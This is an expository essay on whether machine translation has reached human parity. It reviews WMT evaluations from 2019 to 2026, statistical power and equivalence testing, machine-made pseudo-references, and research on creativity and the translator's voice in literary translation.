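WMT's 2019 test already used only texts originally written in the source language. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) pointed to three remaining problems. The judges saw one sentence at a time and could not look ahead, many of them were crowd workers, and those judging German-to-English translations compared them with a reference translation instead of the source.

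Toral repeated the comparison between Facebook's system and the human translations in three directions, using 20 articles (just over 300 sentences) for each. The 14 judges saw the competing translations together, with the neighbouring source sentences, and could open the whole source article. The table shows how often, excluding ties, the professional translators among them preferred the human version.

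| Direction | Human translation | WMT's 2019 result | Human preferred | Toral's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | WMT's reference | Machine ahead | 51.4% of 432 | No significant difference |
| English to Russian | WMT's reference | Tie | 55.1% of 905 | Human ahead |
| German to English | WMT's reference | Not tested | 48.2% of 529 | No significant difference |
| German to English | A second translation | Tie | 59.7% of 544 | Human ahead |

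The German–English result shows how a reference can distort judging. WMT scored the machine translation and a second human translation against a reference, which was another human translation. Toral measured how much the wording of each overlapped with the reference using BLEU, an automatic score based on shared runs of words. The machine translation scored 35.9 and the second human translation 21.9. Yet the translators thought the second human translation was better than the reference, so WMT's judges may have penalised it for its different wording.

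The judges' expertise affected their preferences more in some translation directions than in others. The only non-translator who judged German to English preferred the machine translation to the better human one by 66% to 19%, while both translators preferred the human one. From English to Russian, the non-translators preferred the human translation by about as much as the translators did.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

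Suppose that judges compare a human and a machine translation 100 times, with no ties, and prefer the human one 55 times. A sign test gives p = 0.37, so a researcher would report no significant difference. But the 95% confidence interval for the human share is wide:

0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 100) = 0.55 ± 0.098

Judges may prefer the human translation anywhere from roughly 45% to 65% of the time. The lower end would mean a slight preference for the machine, so the result fits parity as well as it fits a clear human advantage.

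A test's statistical power is the chance that it will detect a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. If judges really preferred the human translation 55% of the time, a study with 100 comparisons would find a significant difference about one time in seven. Reaching 80% power would take about 780 comparisons. Toral's English–Russian test had 905, which is why its 55.1% preference was significant.

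Graham and colleagues calculated the statistical power of the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which Microsoft had used. They assumed a difference about as large as one in Microsoft's own data, with one side's translation scoring higher about 56% of the time. The test would detect this difference 19% of the time with 55 items and 82% of the time with 385.

Microsoft collected at least 1,827 scores per system, but Graham and colleagues found that, once they removed the quality checks, the scores covered only 181 different sentences, about nine scores for each. Only 92 of those sentences were originally written in Chinese. Scoring a sentence nine times gives a reliable score for that sentence, but little evidence of how the system would do on others.

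They therefore ran the comparison again with about 900 different sentences per system, all from Chinese originals and in their original order. The human translation averaged 80.3 and Combo-6 76.5, a significant difference. The judges also rated whole documents, a little over 100 per system. The human translation again scored higher, 78.9 to 76.0, but with so few ratings the difference was not significant, and a team that had collected only these ratings could have claimed parity.

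Evidence for equality requires a different test, called an equivalence test. Researchers first state a margin, which is the largest difference they would consider too small to matter. Suppose they decide that the translations count as equal if judges prefer the human one between 45% and 55% of the time. They then need to rule out a true share of 45% or lower and a true share of 55% or higher. At the usual 5% significance level, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie inside the margin.

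| Result | 90% interval | Within 45–55%? | Within 40–60%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 human wins in 100 | 46.8–63.2% | No | No |
| 50 human wins in 100 | 41.8–58.2% | No | Yes |
| 222 human wins in 432 (Toral, English to German) | 47.4–55.3% | No, narrowly | Yes |

With 100 comparisons, even an exact 50–50 split is not enough to show that two translations are equal to within 5 points. If they really were equal, a study would need about 860 comparisons for an 80% chance of showing it at that margin, or about 215 at a margin of 10 points. Toral's English–German result comes close to passing the 5-point test. These calculations treat every comparison as independent, but the two translators judged the same sentences, so the true interval is probably somewhat wider.

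The word "parity" may lead people to expect evidence of equivalence, as Läubli and colleagues pointed out in 2018, but Microsoft's definition had no margin. The choice of margin depends on what the translation is for. A preference of 55% to 45% might not matter to someone skimming the news, but a publisher choosing a translation of a novel might care a great deal.

### Replies to the rechecks

Graham and colleagues also criticised the two 2018 rechecks. Both used few judges, who often disagreed, and both returned to ranking, which WMT had abandoned partly because of low agreement. Neither considered statistical power. These are reasonable concerns about the size of the human lead, but low power mainly makes a finding of no difference unreliable, and it does not easily explain why both studies found a significant difference in the same direction.

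Their own larger test supported the rechecks' conclusion but weakened the recommendation to use professional judges. The judges were crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and they still scored the human translation higher. Professional judges may therefore be less essential when a study has many different sentences, shows them in context and filters out unreliable workers. The researchers limited their conclusion to the system and test data that Microsoft had used.

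Some claims held up in a narrower form. In the larger test, Combo-6 tied with a human post-edit of Google Translate's output (76.5 to 76.6), and Graham and colleagues accepted the tie as real. Facebook's English–German system was no longer "super-human" but was still on par with the human translation. Toral suggested that this might be because the human translation was not as good as it could have been.

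A claim of human parity depends on which humans the machine should have to match. Toral compared translation with chess, where Deep Blue's achievement was beating the world champion, not an average professional. But no rule decides which translator is best, the way the rules of chess decide who won a game. Toral also asked whose opinion should count, since most people who use machine translation are not translators. If they notice no difference, it is debatable whether an expert's preference should overrule them.

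Averages can also hide where a system fails. Graham, Federmann and colleagues point out in the abstract of *Assessing Human-Parity in Machine Translation on the Segment Level* that a system can beat a human translator on average without doing so on every passage. Freitag and colleagues found that, from English to German, the quality of human translations was steady across documents, while the machines came close to it on some documents and fell well short on others. The machines tended to struggle with the same documents.

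*What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (Fischer and Läubli, 2020) proposes asking what humans and machines each do better instead of comparing overall quality. The researchers trained a system on an insurance company's texts and terminology, and used it to translate company documents from German into English, French and Italian. They then made each document half machine output and half a professional's translation. Ten of the company's own translators corrected these documents and marked any segment with wrong terminology, missing content or typographical errors. The researchers had told them that the whole text was machine output, so that they would treat every segment alike.

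| Segments with the problem, human / machine | English | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed any correction | 13.3% / 24.7% | 28.3% / 37.8% | 26.6% / 20.2% |
| Wrong terminology | 5.3% / 10.0% | 11.4% / 16.4% | 7.4% / 7.7% |
| Missing content | 0.7% / 3.3% | 5.9% / 5.0% | 1.6% / 0.4% |

The machine translations needed significantly more corrections than the human ones in English and French. In Italian they needed fewer, but not significantly. None of the differences in marked errors was significant either, but Fischer and Läubli did not treat this as proof of parity. In English, for example, the machine translation had omissions in five of 150 segments, compared with one for the human translation. Fischer and Läubli noted that this gap might be due to chance, or that the sample might be too small to show a real difference.

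These results suggest that in 2020 a specialised system could come close to a specialist translator on insurance documents. The method would need changes before it could provide much evidence about fiction, because the translators were told not to correct style, and human and machine segments alternated at random, so neither translation could have a consistent voice.

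## Do machines outrank human translators in today's public tests?

WMT's yearly test now ranks human translations alongside machine output, and the organisers have removed several of the weaknesses that undid the first claims of parity. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reported that the human reference reached the winning cluster in 7 of 11 language pairs. In 2025 it did so in only 6 of 15.

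The organisers designed the 2025 test to be difficult. All the source texts were originally in the source language, and judges saw each passage within its document. For news, speech and social media, Kocmi and colleagues used a program to estimate, from the source text alone, how hard each document would be to translate, and kept the hardest. They took English news only from opinion pieces, which tend to be more complex in style than ordinary reports. The test covered 60 systems. The organisers used automatic scores to choose about 18 for each language pair, and people then judged the half of the test set on which the translations differed most. In the pairs that used ESA, each entry's average comes from roughly 160 to 225 passages, each scored twice.

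### Where the human translations ranked in 2025

The table lists the 15 language pairs that had a human translation. Two pairs used MQM, where a score closer to zero is better.

| Direction | Judges | Human score (rank) | Best machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | Professional translators | 87.5 (1) | 77.6 |
| English to Estonian | Professional translators | 83.1 (1) | 78.8 |
| English to Japanese | Translators or linguists | 89.2 (1) | 85.8 |
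| Japanese to Chinese, MQM | Professional translators | −3.5 (1) | −4.4 |
| English to Korean, MQM | Professional translators | −1.9 (1–3) | −2.5 |
| English to Chinese | Translators or linguists | 82.1 (11–13) | 88.4 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | Paid expert crowd | 78.5 (1) | 77.0 |
| English to Bhojpuri | Paid expert crowd | 92.6 (2–3) | 94.9 |
| English to Maasai | Paid expert crowd | 9.6 (2) | 9.8 |
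| English to Ukrainian | Paid expert crowd | 87.3 (5–8) | 90.3 |
| English to Serbian | Paid expert crowd | 88.7 (6) | 94.2 |
| English to Russian | Paid expert crowd | 70.5 (9–11) | 83.4 |
| English to Czech | University annotators | 84.5 (3–4) | 88.7 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | University annotators | 90.1 (4–6) | 92.9 |
| Czech to German | University annotators | 82.8 (9–12) | 90.7 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most successful system. Among the machine systems, it was in the top group in 14 of the 16 language pairs that people judged. Kocmi and colleagues report that it equalled or beat the human translation in 10 of those 14, but their total seems to include English–Italian, which had no human translation. Removing that pair leaves nine, and adding English–Chinese makes ten again, because Gemini was statistically level with the human translation there, although several other systems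 did better.

One of the ten results, for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, means very little. Gemini beat the professional translation by 9.8 to 9.6 on a 100-point scale. Such a low score for a professional translation may mean that the translation or the judging was flawed. Systems also often produced Swahili instead of Maasai, and the judges agreed with one another less than for any other language pair.

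The clearest human wins were in Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese. Icelandic and Estonian have few speakers, so systems have less text to learn from, and scores drop sharply after Gemini's. The second-best Icelandic system scored 68.3, almost 20 points behind the human translation. Humans also won in Egyptian Arabic, but GPT-4.1 finished only 1.5 points behind. That win partly reflects a mistake by many systems, which wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the dialect the task called for.

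Japanese is harder to explain this way, since systems have plenty of Japanese text to learn from. The comparison with Chinese is useful because the English sources were the same and Microsoft supplied both sets of judges. The human reference translation came first in Japanese, but ten systems had higher averages than the reference in Chinese. The winner in Chinese, Algharb, was a fairly small model with 14 billion parameters. The systems may have been stronger in Chinese, or the Chinese reference may have been weaker. The organisers acknowledge that quality may vary between the agencies that produced the references.

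They also had two LLMs score the references from 0 to 100. The Japanese reference averaged 81.0, the Chinese 74.6 and the Russian 69.7, the lowest of the 13 scored. This suggests that the Russian reference ranked low with the human judges at least partly because it was a weak translation. But the LLMs gave the second-lowest score to the Icelandic reference, which the human judges rated easily the best Icelandic translation, so the LLM scores are only weak evidence of a reference's quality.

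Who the judges were probably mattered too. Kocmi and colleagues call them professional annotators, but their backgrounds varied. In six language pairs they were professional translators or linguists, and the human translation reached the winning cluster in five of the six. In the other nine pairs they were selected crowd workers or a university's mix of linguists, researchers and students, and the human translation reached the winning cluster in one. This fits the earlier finding by Freitag and colleagues that less expert judges undervalue good human translations. But the comparison is not controlled, because the pairs also differ in their languages, their references and the strength of the competing systems.

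Some of the rankings come from only one or two annotators. One annotator judged all of English–Czech, and another judged all of Czech–German. Two people judged English–Ukrainian, taking an average of 23 seconds per passage, or 0.3 seconds per source word. That is hardly enough time to read both the source and the translation, though a judge who has just read the same source with another system's translation can go faster.

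Even trained judges differ a good deal over a single passage. In *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), ten annotators with English degrees scored the same Chinese–English translations from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged 15.6 points. Averaging over many passages removes much of this noise, but not a preference that all the judges share.

Slower judging can also move the human translation up. In the English–Russian texts from 2024 that Popov and colleagues rechecked, WMT's judges had ranked the human translation third of eight, with 89.1 points against 90.5 for the best system, Dubformer. Professional translators who spent several minutes on each passage gave both about 83.9. But when the researchers converted the same translators' marks into an MQM penalty, the human translation was third again, with 9.4 penalty points to Dubformer's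 8.2. Only about one passage in eight came from fiction, so the result mostly concerns other kinds of text.

The rereading of 40 English–Serbian documents from 2025 favoured the machine more clearly. The official judges had overlooked some words that do not exist in Serbian and marked some correct passages as errors. They had also penalised translations in the Latin alphabet inconsistently, giving them scores from 10 to 90. The researcher thought the judges might have underrated the human translation, but still found it clearly worse than Gemini's and about as good as GPT-4.1's. Of the 15 translations with no errors, Gemini produced seven and the human translators three.

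### Why did fiction score highest?

For most target languages, the leading entry, whether machine or human, did better on fiction than on anything else. The table shows four examples of translation from English. In Icelandic, the leading entry was the human translation.

| Into | Fiction | News | Social media | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 98.3 | 87.7 | 92.4 | 83.7 |
| Japanese | 98.4 | 88.9 | 92.1 | 86.3 |
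| Russian | 94.8 | 83.6 | 83.7 | 77.0 |
| Icelandic | 87.4 | 88.4 | 86.8 | 87.3 |

Fiction came top in 11 of the 12 English pairs that used ESA, with Icelandic the only exception. These scores all come from the two chapters of one amateur story, which the organisers chose because it was recent, had a good narrative and contained nothing explicit or harmful. The test had no Czech fiction, and its only other fiction was two Japanese stories by Yamamoto Shūgorō, *Bishōjo Ichiban-nori* ("Pretty Girl, First to Arrive", 1938) and *Omokage* ("Reminiscence", 1942). The organisers picked them partly because modern readers would find the prose accessible.

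The organisers' first explanation, that they had made the other texts harder but not the stories, fits the 2024 results. That year, before they began selecting texts for difficulty, Kocmi and colleagues found fiction about as hard to translate as news and social media. A change in the texts could therefore account for much of the gap. The human reference for the story also scored higher than the one for the news articles in all ten English pairs for which the LLM judges scored the references (74.3 against 66.3 in Russian, for example). If people and machines both did better on the story, it was probably an easy text.

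Their other explanation is that judges looking for errors may miss a loss of style. The LLM scores cannot rule this out, because an LLM may miss it too. ESA's guidelines did include a matching style at the top of the scale, but most judges spent between 20 and 100 seconds on a passage. In the Serbian rereading, the reader found 15 translations error-free, of which only three were from fiction and 11 were from social media. Both explanations could be true, and the published scores do not show how much each contributed.

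If a machine scores 98 out of 100 for a competent translation of the story, a gifted translator who catches the narrator's humour and gives each character a distinct voice can lead by at most two points. A judge who rounds to the nearest five might record no lead at all. A test like this can detect a bad translation of the story, but it does not reliably distinguish a good one from an excellent one.

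The Icelandic human translation scored no higher on the story, the easier text, than on the news (87.4 against 88.4). It still ranked first, about ten points ahead of the best Icelandic system over the whole test. The Icelandic judges were translators with 3 to 25 years' experience, and they marked more errors per passage than the judges of any other language pair using ESA, partly because many of the systems were poor. They may have been stricter about fiction, but one translation in one language is too little evidence to tell.

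The main limitation is that the English results cover only one author's plain modern storytelling. They could look quite different for a dense literary novel, a comic one or a poem. More judges or more passages from the same chapters would not fix this.

### The 2026 results

In 2026, WMT's judges scored both from-scratch and post-edited human translations. Diptesh Kanojia and colleagues, who wrote *In the Blind* and entered the competition themselves, later recalculated the rankings from the judgements WMT released. Their figures cover 44 entries in 16 language pairs. Human translation from scratch had the highest average. Post-edited human translation came eighth or second, depending on how they averaged.

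The researchers tried two methods because the release does not explain how WMT calculates its official score. If every passage counts equally, post-editing is eighth, behind six of the competing systems. If every document counts equally, it is second. Each speech transcript counted as one passage and one document, while a software document could contain up to 37 passages. Speech therefore made up about a fifth of the passages in the researchers' own entry but two thirds of the documents. The human translators did especially well on speech, where judges compared the translations with the original video. The written source was an automatic transcript with recognition errors, so a system that relied on it was at a disadvantage.

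There were human translations for only six of the 16 language pairs: English into Estonian, German, Icelandic and Japanese, Czech into German, and Chinese into Japanese. Human translations had clearly won three of these pairs the year before. The systems' averages cover a wider range of languages, so the human translators' first place in the overall table does not mean that they beat every system on the same texts.

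A better comparison uses only passages that both sides translated. Kanojia and colleagues compared each kind of human translation with their own entry, PseudoRef, which combined the output of several machine translation models:

| Human version | Passages | Human score | PseudoRef on the same passages | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 1,363 | 83.7 | 78.0 | 5.7 |
| Post-edited | 1,470 | 80.5 | 74.7 | 5.8 |

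The from-scratch translations scored 3.2 points higher than the post-edited ones, but PseudoRef also scored 3.3 points higher on the passages translated from scratch, so those passages were probably easier. Relative to PseudoRef, the two kinds of human translation were about equally good. An automatic judge had rated the post-edited versions far above the others, but these human scores don't support so large a difference.

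PseudoRef also allows an indirect comparison between the human translators and the best machines. In the same six language pairs, six of the strongest systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored 2.7 to 9.5 points above it. Their average lead, weighted by the number of passages in each pair, was about 5.3 points, close to the human translators' 5.7 and 5.8. This suggests that the human translators and the leading systems were roughly level. The comparison is only approximate because the two calculations do not use exactly the same passages, and the average may hide a clear win for either side in one language.

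The texts for the 16 pairs were speech transcripts, social media posts, news, software, educational material and fact-checking articles. None were fiction, so the 2026 results contain nothing new about stories or poems.

Zheng and colleagues ran several models released since the competition, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 20 of the 2026 language pairs, but used two LLMs to score the results. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash received the top score and was also one of the two judges. The scores may show that the models are still improving, but they don't show how a person would compare the models' translations with a human translator's.

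### References made by machines

Ten of the 16 language pairs in *In the Blind* had no human translation. Human references are expensive and hard to commission for dozens of languages. PseudoRef was an attempt to fill the gap with pseudo-references, machine translations that stand in for a human reference in automatic scoring.

The researchers had seven models translate 3,277 documents with various prompts, which gave up to 26 candidate translations of each. Three automatic metrics then scored the candidates without a reference translation, and a program chose one for each document. GPT-5.5 could correct the weakest choices, but it supplied only 29 documents in the final version.

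Their first selection method unexpectedly chose some translations in the wrong language. It appeared to do this in 154 documents, although nine of these were false alarms over Indonesian. Of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, because the metrics gave the Russian high scores for its fluency. The researchers fixed this by adding a program that identifies languages and lowering a candidate's score when it seemed to be in the wrong one.

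Another problem became clear only when people judged the results. The pseudo-reference scored within about two points of the strongest systems where the program had kept a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini, but trailed them by 14 to 17 points where it had chosen one from a smaller open translation model. The strongest systems did about equally well on both groups of texts, so the gap came from the choice of translation, not the difficulty of the source.

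These imperfect references still worked reasonably well for ranking systems. The researchers scored 30 systems by how many short runs of characters their translations shared with a reference, then compared that ranking with the human judges' ranking. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the agreement was 0.83 with the pseudo-references and 0.82 with a human translation.

The one exception was GPT-5.5, which came first across all 16 pairs when the researchers scored systems against the pseudo-references but eighth with the human judges. It had written 23% of the pseudo-references, so it was partly scored against its own wording. A similar bias could be serious in fiction, where a good translator may choose words that no machine would. A pseudo-reference also cannot support a claim of human parity, since there is no human translation to match.

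### Are human references still the best translations?

Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, argue that machines do not outrank human translators. Their evidence comes from WMT's MQM campaigns between 2022 and 2024, in which annotators marked errors in both the human references and the machine translations. Where a table row shows two ranks, there were two references.

| Year and direction | Rank of the reference | Passages with an error |
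|---|---|---|
| 2022, English to German | 1 and 3 of 16 | 30.3% |
| 2022, English to Russian | 1 of 16 | 40.5% |
| 2022, English to Chinese | 1 of 13 | 86.2% |
| 2023, English to German | 1 of 13 | 58.9% |
| 2023, Hebrew to English | 1 of 13 | 30.2% |
| 2023, Chinese to English | 12 of 16 | 86.7% |
| 2024, English to German | 6 and 9 of 19 | 41.9% |
| 2024, English to Spanish | 8 of 15 | 18.6% |
| 2024, Japanese to Chinese | 2 of 15 | 31.8% |

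A reference came first in five of the six pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024. Improvement in the competing systems explains the lower ranks better than errors in the references alone. The English–Chinese reference of 2022 had errors in 86.2% of its passages and still came first, while the English–Spanish reference of 2024 had the smallest share of faulty passages and finished eighth. Annotators also differ in strictness, and a passage with one misplaced comma counts the same in the last column as one with three serious mistranslations.

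Three language pairs are a small basis for a general claim, and the next year's results only partly support it. In 2025, WMT used MQM for two pairs. The human reference came first in Japanese to Chinese, where a machine had won in 2024, and shared the winning cluster in English to Korean. But the reference was outside the winning cluster in nine of the 13 pairs that used ESA. A reference is often not the best translation available, though it sometimes is.

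The contest also somewhat favors machines, because a single human translation usually faces 15 or more machine translations and only one of them has to beat it. The best machine can therefore win even if the typical machine is no better than the typical translator. The human result depends on the choice of translator too, and in 2024 the two English–German human references finished three places apart. If WMT entered 15 human translations, the best of them might do much better than an average one.

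Kim and colleagues also tested how mistakes in a reference affect scores. They took human post-edited translations from English into German, Chinese and Korean, and damaged them in seven ways, such as adding an unrelated sentence or reversing a negative. They scored the same machine translations against the clean and the damaged versions. Replacing names, such as changing "Vicente Siso's painting" to "Pablo Picasso's painting", caused the most trouble. About a quarter of the time, even the two most reliable metrics scored the machine translation higher when the reference had the wrong name. When the researchers ranked nine systems, this kind of damage reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs.

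Errors in names made up between 2.6% and 14.7% of all errors in the three sets of references for which annotators recorded them separately. They matter most for automatic scores, because a bilingual judge who can see the source may notice that the painter's name is wrong.

Together with the 2025 rankings, this is good evidence that the best systems can match or beat an ordinary agency translation in many languages, at least when judges read short passages and look for errors. But some of those agency translations were excellent and others were probably poor, so beating one does not show that a machine would beat a skilled literary translator working with an editor.

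WMT's method also makes it difficult to include published translations. The organisers look for recent texts and commission new translations of them, so that neither is likely to be in the systems' training data. A well-known novel translated decades ago is unsuitable because a model may have been trained on both the original and the translation. An experiment that uses a published translation needs another safeguard, such as choosing a book whose translation came out after the model's training data ends.

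## What does literary translation require that error counts miss?

"Are you tired?" is an accurate and natural translation of the French question *T'es fatigué, toi?*, and a judge marking errors would find none. The literary translator Daniel Hahn used the line in *The Observer* to show how much such a translation can leave out. The blog post *More on AI Translation* (languagehat, 2025) reproduces a summary of the example by Victoria Livingstone, who has worked in translation quality control. The spelling *fatigué* shows that the speaker is addressing a man or a boy, since the feminine is *fatiguée*. The informal *toi* marks a change, because the characters had spoken to each other more formally earlier in the book. Modern English has only one "you", so the translator has to decide whether the new closeness matters enough to show in some other way, perhaps with a first name or a more relaxed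 "You tired?"

### More than the meaning

Wordplay can disappear even when the translator changes nothing. The title of Kurt Vonnegut's 1962 story *2BR02B*, read aloud in English with the zero as "naught", echoes Hamlet's "to be or not to be". The Catalan and Dutch words for "two" sound nothing like "to", so copying the title into either language loses the pun.

Translation can also lose deliberate ambiguity. The French *sa main* means either "his hand" or "her hand", so a crime novelist can use it to hide the killer's sex. If the killer is a man, "his hand" is a correct translation, but it gives away part of the plot.

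Cultural references depend on what readers already know. Deepa Bhasthi, who won the 2025 International Booker Prize for a translation from Kannada, says in Epigram's *Robot readers* (2025) that many Kannada words contain "whole cultural worlds". Livingstone gives an example from a television notice that began "Imagine water pollution as rubber duckies". A colleague from Mexico City found the literal *patito de hule* bizarre as the centre of the comparison, and Livingstone recalls that they settled on *juguetes* ("toys"). In 2025 ChatGPT produced the literal version, which Livingstone called uninspired. But the notice showed thousands of yellow ducks, so "toys" matched the picture less closely.

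Register, dialogue and rhythm often depend on a choice between two correct wordings. *Machine translation, ethics and the literary translator's voice* (Kenny and Winters, 2020) gives examples from German versions of F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Beautiful and Damned*. "Moonlight" can be the neutral *Mondlicht* or the poetic *Mondenschein*. When a character says "I don't think that's right", *Ich glaube nicht, dass das richtig ist* is correct, but *Ich finde das nicht richtig* is closer to the way people talk. For "but I rather like Rachael", the translator wrote *aber Rachael mag ich ziemlich gern*, moving the name forward to stress it.

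A novel's voice comes from thousands of choices of wording. Few of the flatter choices would deserve to be marked as errors, but a book translated that way throughout is duller to read.

### Counting creative solutions

In *Creativity in translation*, Guerberof-Arenas and Toral (2022) tried to measure creativity, which error counts leave out. They define it as a combination of novelty and acceptability, so a solution must be new and also suit the text. Their method adapts earlier work by the translation scholar Gerrit Bayer-Hohenwarter.

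Annotators first mark "units of creative potential" in the source text. These are the places where a translator will probably have to solve a problem instead of translating routinely. The researchers list 15 kinds, including metaphors, puns, idioms, slang, rhyme and unusual punctuation. Reviewers then look at what the translator did with each unit. They count three kinds of departure from the literal wording as creative shifts:

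- **Abstraction** makes the wording vaguer or more general, as "toys" does for "rubber duckies".
- **Concretisation** makes it more explicit or detailed.
- **Modification** uses a different solution, such as another metaphor.

A translation that reproduces the original idea or image gets no credit, however well it works, and neither does an omission. Reviewers can also reject a solution as unacceptable.

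The reviewers also mark errors, at 1 point for a minor one, 5 for a major one and 15 for a critical one. They give "kudos" for exceptionally good solutions. The formula combines all of this:

creativity score = (creative shifts ÷ units of creative potential − (error points − kudos) ÷ words in the source) × 100

The invented German story about the old man at the window, which served earlier to compare MQM and ESA, is 20 words long. Suppose the annotators mark two units in it: the set phrase *regnete es in Strömen* and the last sentence, which puts the letter first for emphasis. Version B has "the rain was coming down in sheets" and "Three days now, and he still hadn't touched the note". If both count as modifications, and "note" costs one point, the score is:

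(2 ÷ 2 − 1 ÷ 20) × 100 = 95

Version A has no errors. It scores 0 if the reviewers decide that it merely reproduces both units. But "raining heavily" is vaguer than the German phrase, so a reviewer could call it an abstraction, and A would then score 50. The livelier version has the higher creativity score in both cases, although it ranked lower on a plain MQM count. The creativity score could also give the flat phrase as much credit as the vivid one.

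### The Vonnegut experiment

Guerberof-Arenas and Toral applied the formula to three versions of *2BR02B* in Catalan and three in Dutch. The machine translations came from neural systems that were trained on novels and predate today's LLMs. Four professional literary translators, two for each language, each translated half of the story from scratch and post-edited the machine's version of the other half. The researchers then joined the halves, so the full human and post-edited versions each contained work by both translators. Five other literary translators reviewed the texts without knowing how each was produced.

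| Version | Creative shifts (185 units) | Error points | Kudos | Creativity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan, human | 82 | 31 | 5 | 43 |
| Catalan, post-edited | 65 | 66 | 3 | 33 |
| Catalan, raw MT | 15 | 416 | 0 | −8 |
| Dutch, human | 79 | 75 | 31 | 41 |
| Dutch, post-edited | 63 | 221 | 8 | 25 |
| Dutch, raw MT | 26 | 528 | 1 | −7 |

The machine translations scored below zero because they lost more points for errors than they gained for their few shifts. They tended to translate figurative language literally. For example, "Good gravy, no!" became *Mooie jus, nee!* in Dutch, which refers to actual gravy. Both Dutch reviewers replaced it with *Goeie grutten*, a mild exclamation.

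The same translators produced the post-edited and the fully human versions, but when they started from machine output, they made fewer creative shifts and left two to three times as many error points. Some reviewers assumed that different translators had done the two versions. Post-editing took less than half the keystrokes but saved no time overall, averaging 220 seconds per paragraph against 216 for translating from scratch. The Catalan translators were faster when post-editing, while the Dutch translators, who had no experience of it, were slower.

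In interviews, the translators said the machine's suggestions had "primed or conditioned" them, and one compared the effect to wearing a corset. The Dutch pair changed less of the machine's text than the Catalan pair, and reviewers gave their post-edited version lower ratings.

This was a small study of one story, and some of the counting was uncertain. The two annotators who marked the units of creative potential agreed on only 77 of the 185. The reviewers' agreement on errors was low for the human translations, with a kappa of 0.14 in Catalan and 0.24 in Dutch. They agreed somewhat better on creative shifts (0.46 and 0.42). These problems can't explain the large difference between human and raw machine translation, but the 10-point gap in Catalan between human and post-edited translation is less certain.

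### The translator's voice

A translated novel also contains the translator's own voice. Kenny and Winters look for it in stylistic habits that recur across a translator's books and that neither the source text nor the rules of the language can explain. They studied Hans-Christian Oeser, who has translated more than 160 works of literature into German. He tends to start sentences with words other than the subject, chooses elevated vocabulary where it suits the text, and writes dialogue that resembles real speech.

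Oeser published a translation of *The Beautiful and Damned* in 1998. About twenty years later, the researchers sent him a 1,370-word excerpt that the commercial system DeepL had translated. They asked him to revise it to his usual standard, making it "an Oeser", without consulting his earlier version.

They then counted three of Oeser's habits: the altered word order, colloquial dialogue and elevated vocabulary. In 36 places he kept DeepL's wording where his 1998 translation had shown one of these habits, such as leaving *Mondlicht* where he had once written *Mondenschein*. In 38 places he changed DeepL's text in a way typical of his style. Twenty-one of those changes restored his 1998 wording, and 17 were new. One new change turned "he had asked her to marry him" into *hatte er um ihre Hand angehalten* ("had asked for her hand").

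The 1998 version therefore had 57 of these features (36 + 21) and the post-edited version had 38, a drop of about a third. Some of that drop may have nothing to do with DeepL. The researchers had picked the excerpt because its 1998 translation was unusually rich in Oeser's habits, so even a new translation from scratch might have had fewer. Oeser's taste may also have changed in twenty years. The individual examples are better evidence that machine output can influence an experienced translator, since *Mondlicht* was acceptable German and he had no reason to change it.

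Oeser also worried about who would own such a text. In Counterpoint (2020), a magazine for literary translators, he asked whether it was the work of the machine, the translator or both, and whether publishers might use the software as a reason to pay less.

Some translators have had better experiences. Literary Hub's *Can ChatGPT Produce a Version of Proust Worth Reading?* describes a webinar by Andrew Rothwell, a translator of Proust, who said that an AI platform had reduced the mental effort of translating and made it resemble "collaborative drafting". The webinar ended with a discount on subscriptions to the platform, so it was partly a sales event. Rothwell had also finished translating the novel before he used the software to rework its first section. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral left open whether machine output would constrain translators less if they saw it only after making their own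 first attempt. Rothwell's case suggests it might, though nobody measured the result.

### The same question with language models

The Vonnegut experiment, part of the CREAMT project, tested systems that translators would now consider old. In *Extending CREAMT*, Castaldo, Castilho and colleagues (2025) returned to the question using LLMs and, again, professional literary translators. This time post-editing took significantly less time than translating from scratch, and the two methods produced similarly creative translations. The post-edited translations also differed only minimally in creativity from the raw machine output.

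These findings imply that the raw output had come close to human translation on this measure, a large change from scores of −8 and −7. But the difference between raw and post-edited text may be small either because the LLM's solutions were good enough to keep or because the translators accepted them for the reasons that Oeser accepted *Mondlicht*. In the preprint, Castaldo and colleagues limited their optimism to "high-resource" languages, which have plenty of text for a model to learn from.

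Other evidence from 2025 was less favourable. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) summarises a comparison of ChatGPT prompts for creative literary translation. A minimal instruction to translate creatively worked best, but no prompt brought the output close to human translation in most of the languages. The paper also cites research on Moroccan Arabic idioms, metaphors and proverbs, which found that recognising a figurative meaning and producing a figurative translation are distinct abilities. A model that can explain a pun may therefore still translate it literally. Stronger models have appeared since these experiments, so the results are weaker evidence about the systems publishers could use now.

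### Does the score reward departure for its own sake?

Guerberof-Arenas and Toral subtract points for errors in their creativity score because a translator could otherwise raise it by avoiding the literal wording wherever possible. They point out that a score based on novelty alone would reward translators for ignoring the author's intention and machines for inventing content.

The deduction for errors is small, however. In the Vonnegut story, each creative shift adds 0.54 to the score (100 ÷ 185), while each error point removes 0.04 (100 ÷ 2,548). One shift therefore outweighs 13 minor errors or two major ones.

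Vonnegut's character asks "What man in my shoes wouldn't be happy?" The post-edited Catalan version reads *Qui estaria content al meu lloc?*, or "Who would be happy in my place?" The translator replaced the English idiom with a natural Catalan one but dropped the negative, so the line means the opposite. All three reviewers restored the *no* in their corrections and classified the line as a creative shift, but only one marked it as a major mistranslation. Even with that reviewer's five-point penalty, the line raises the score by about 0.34.

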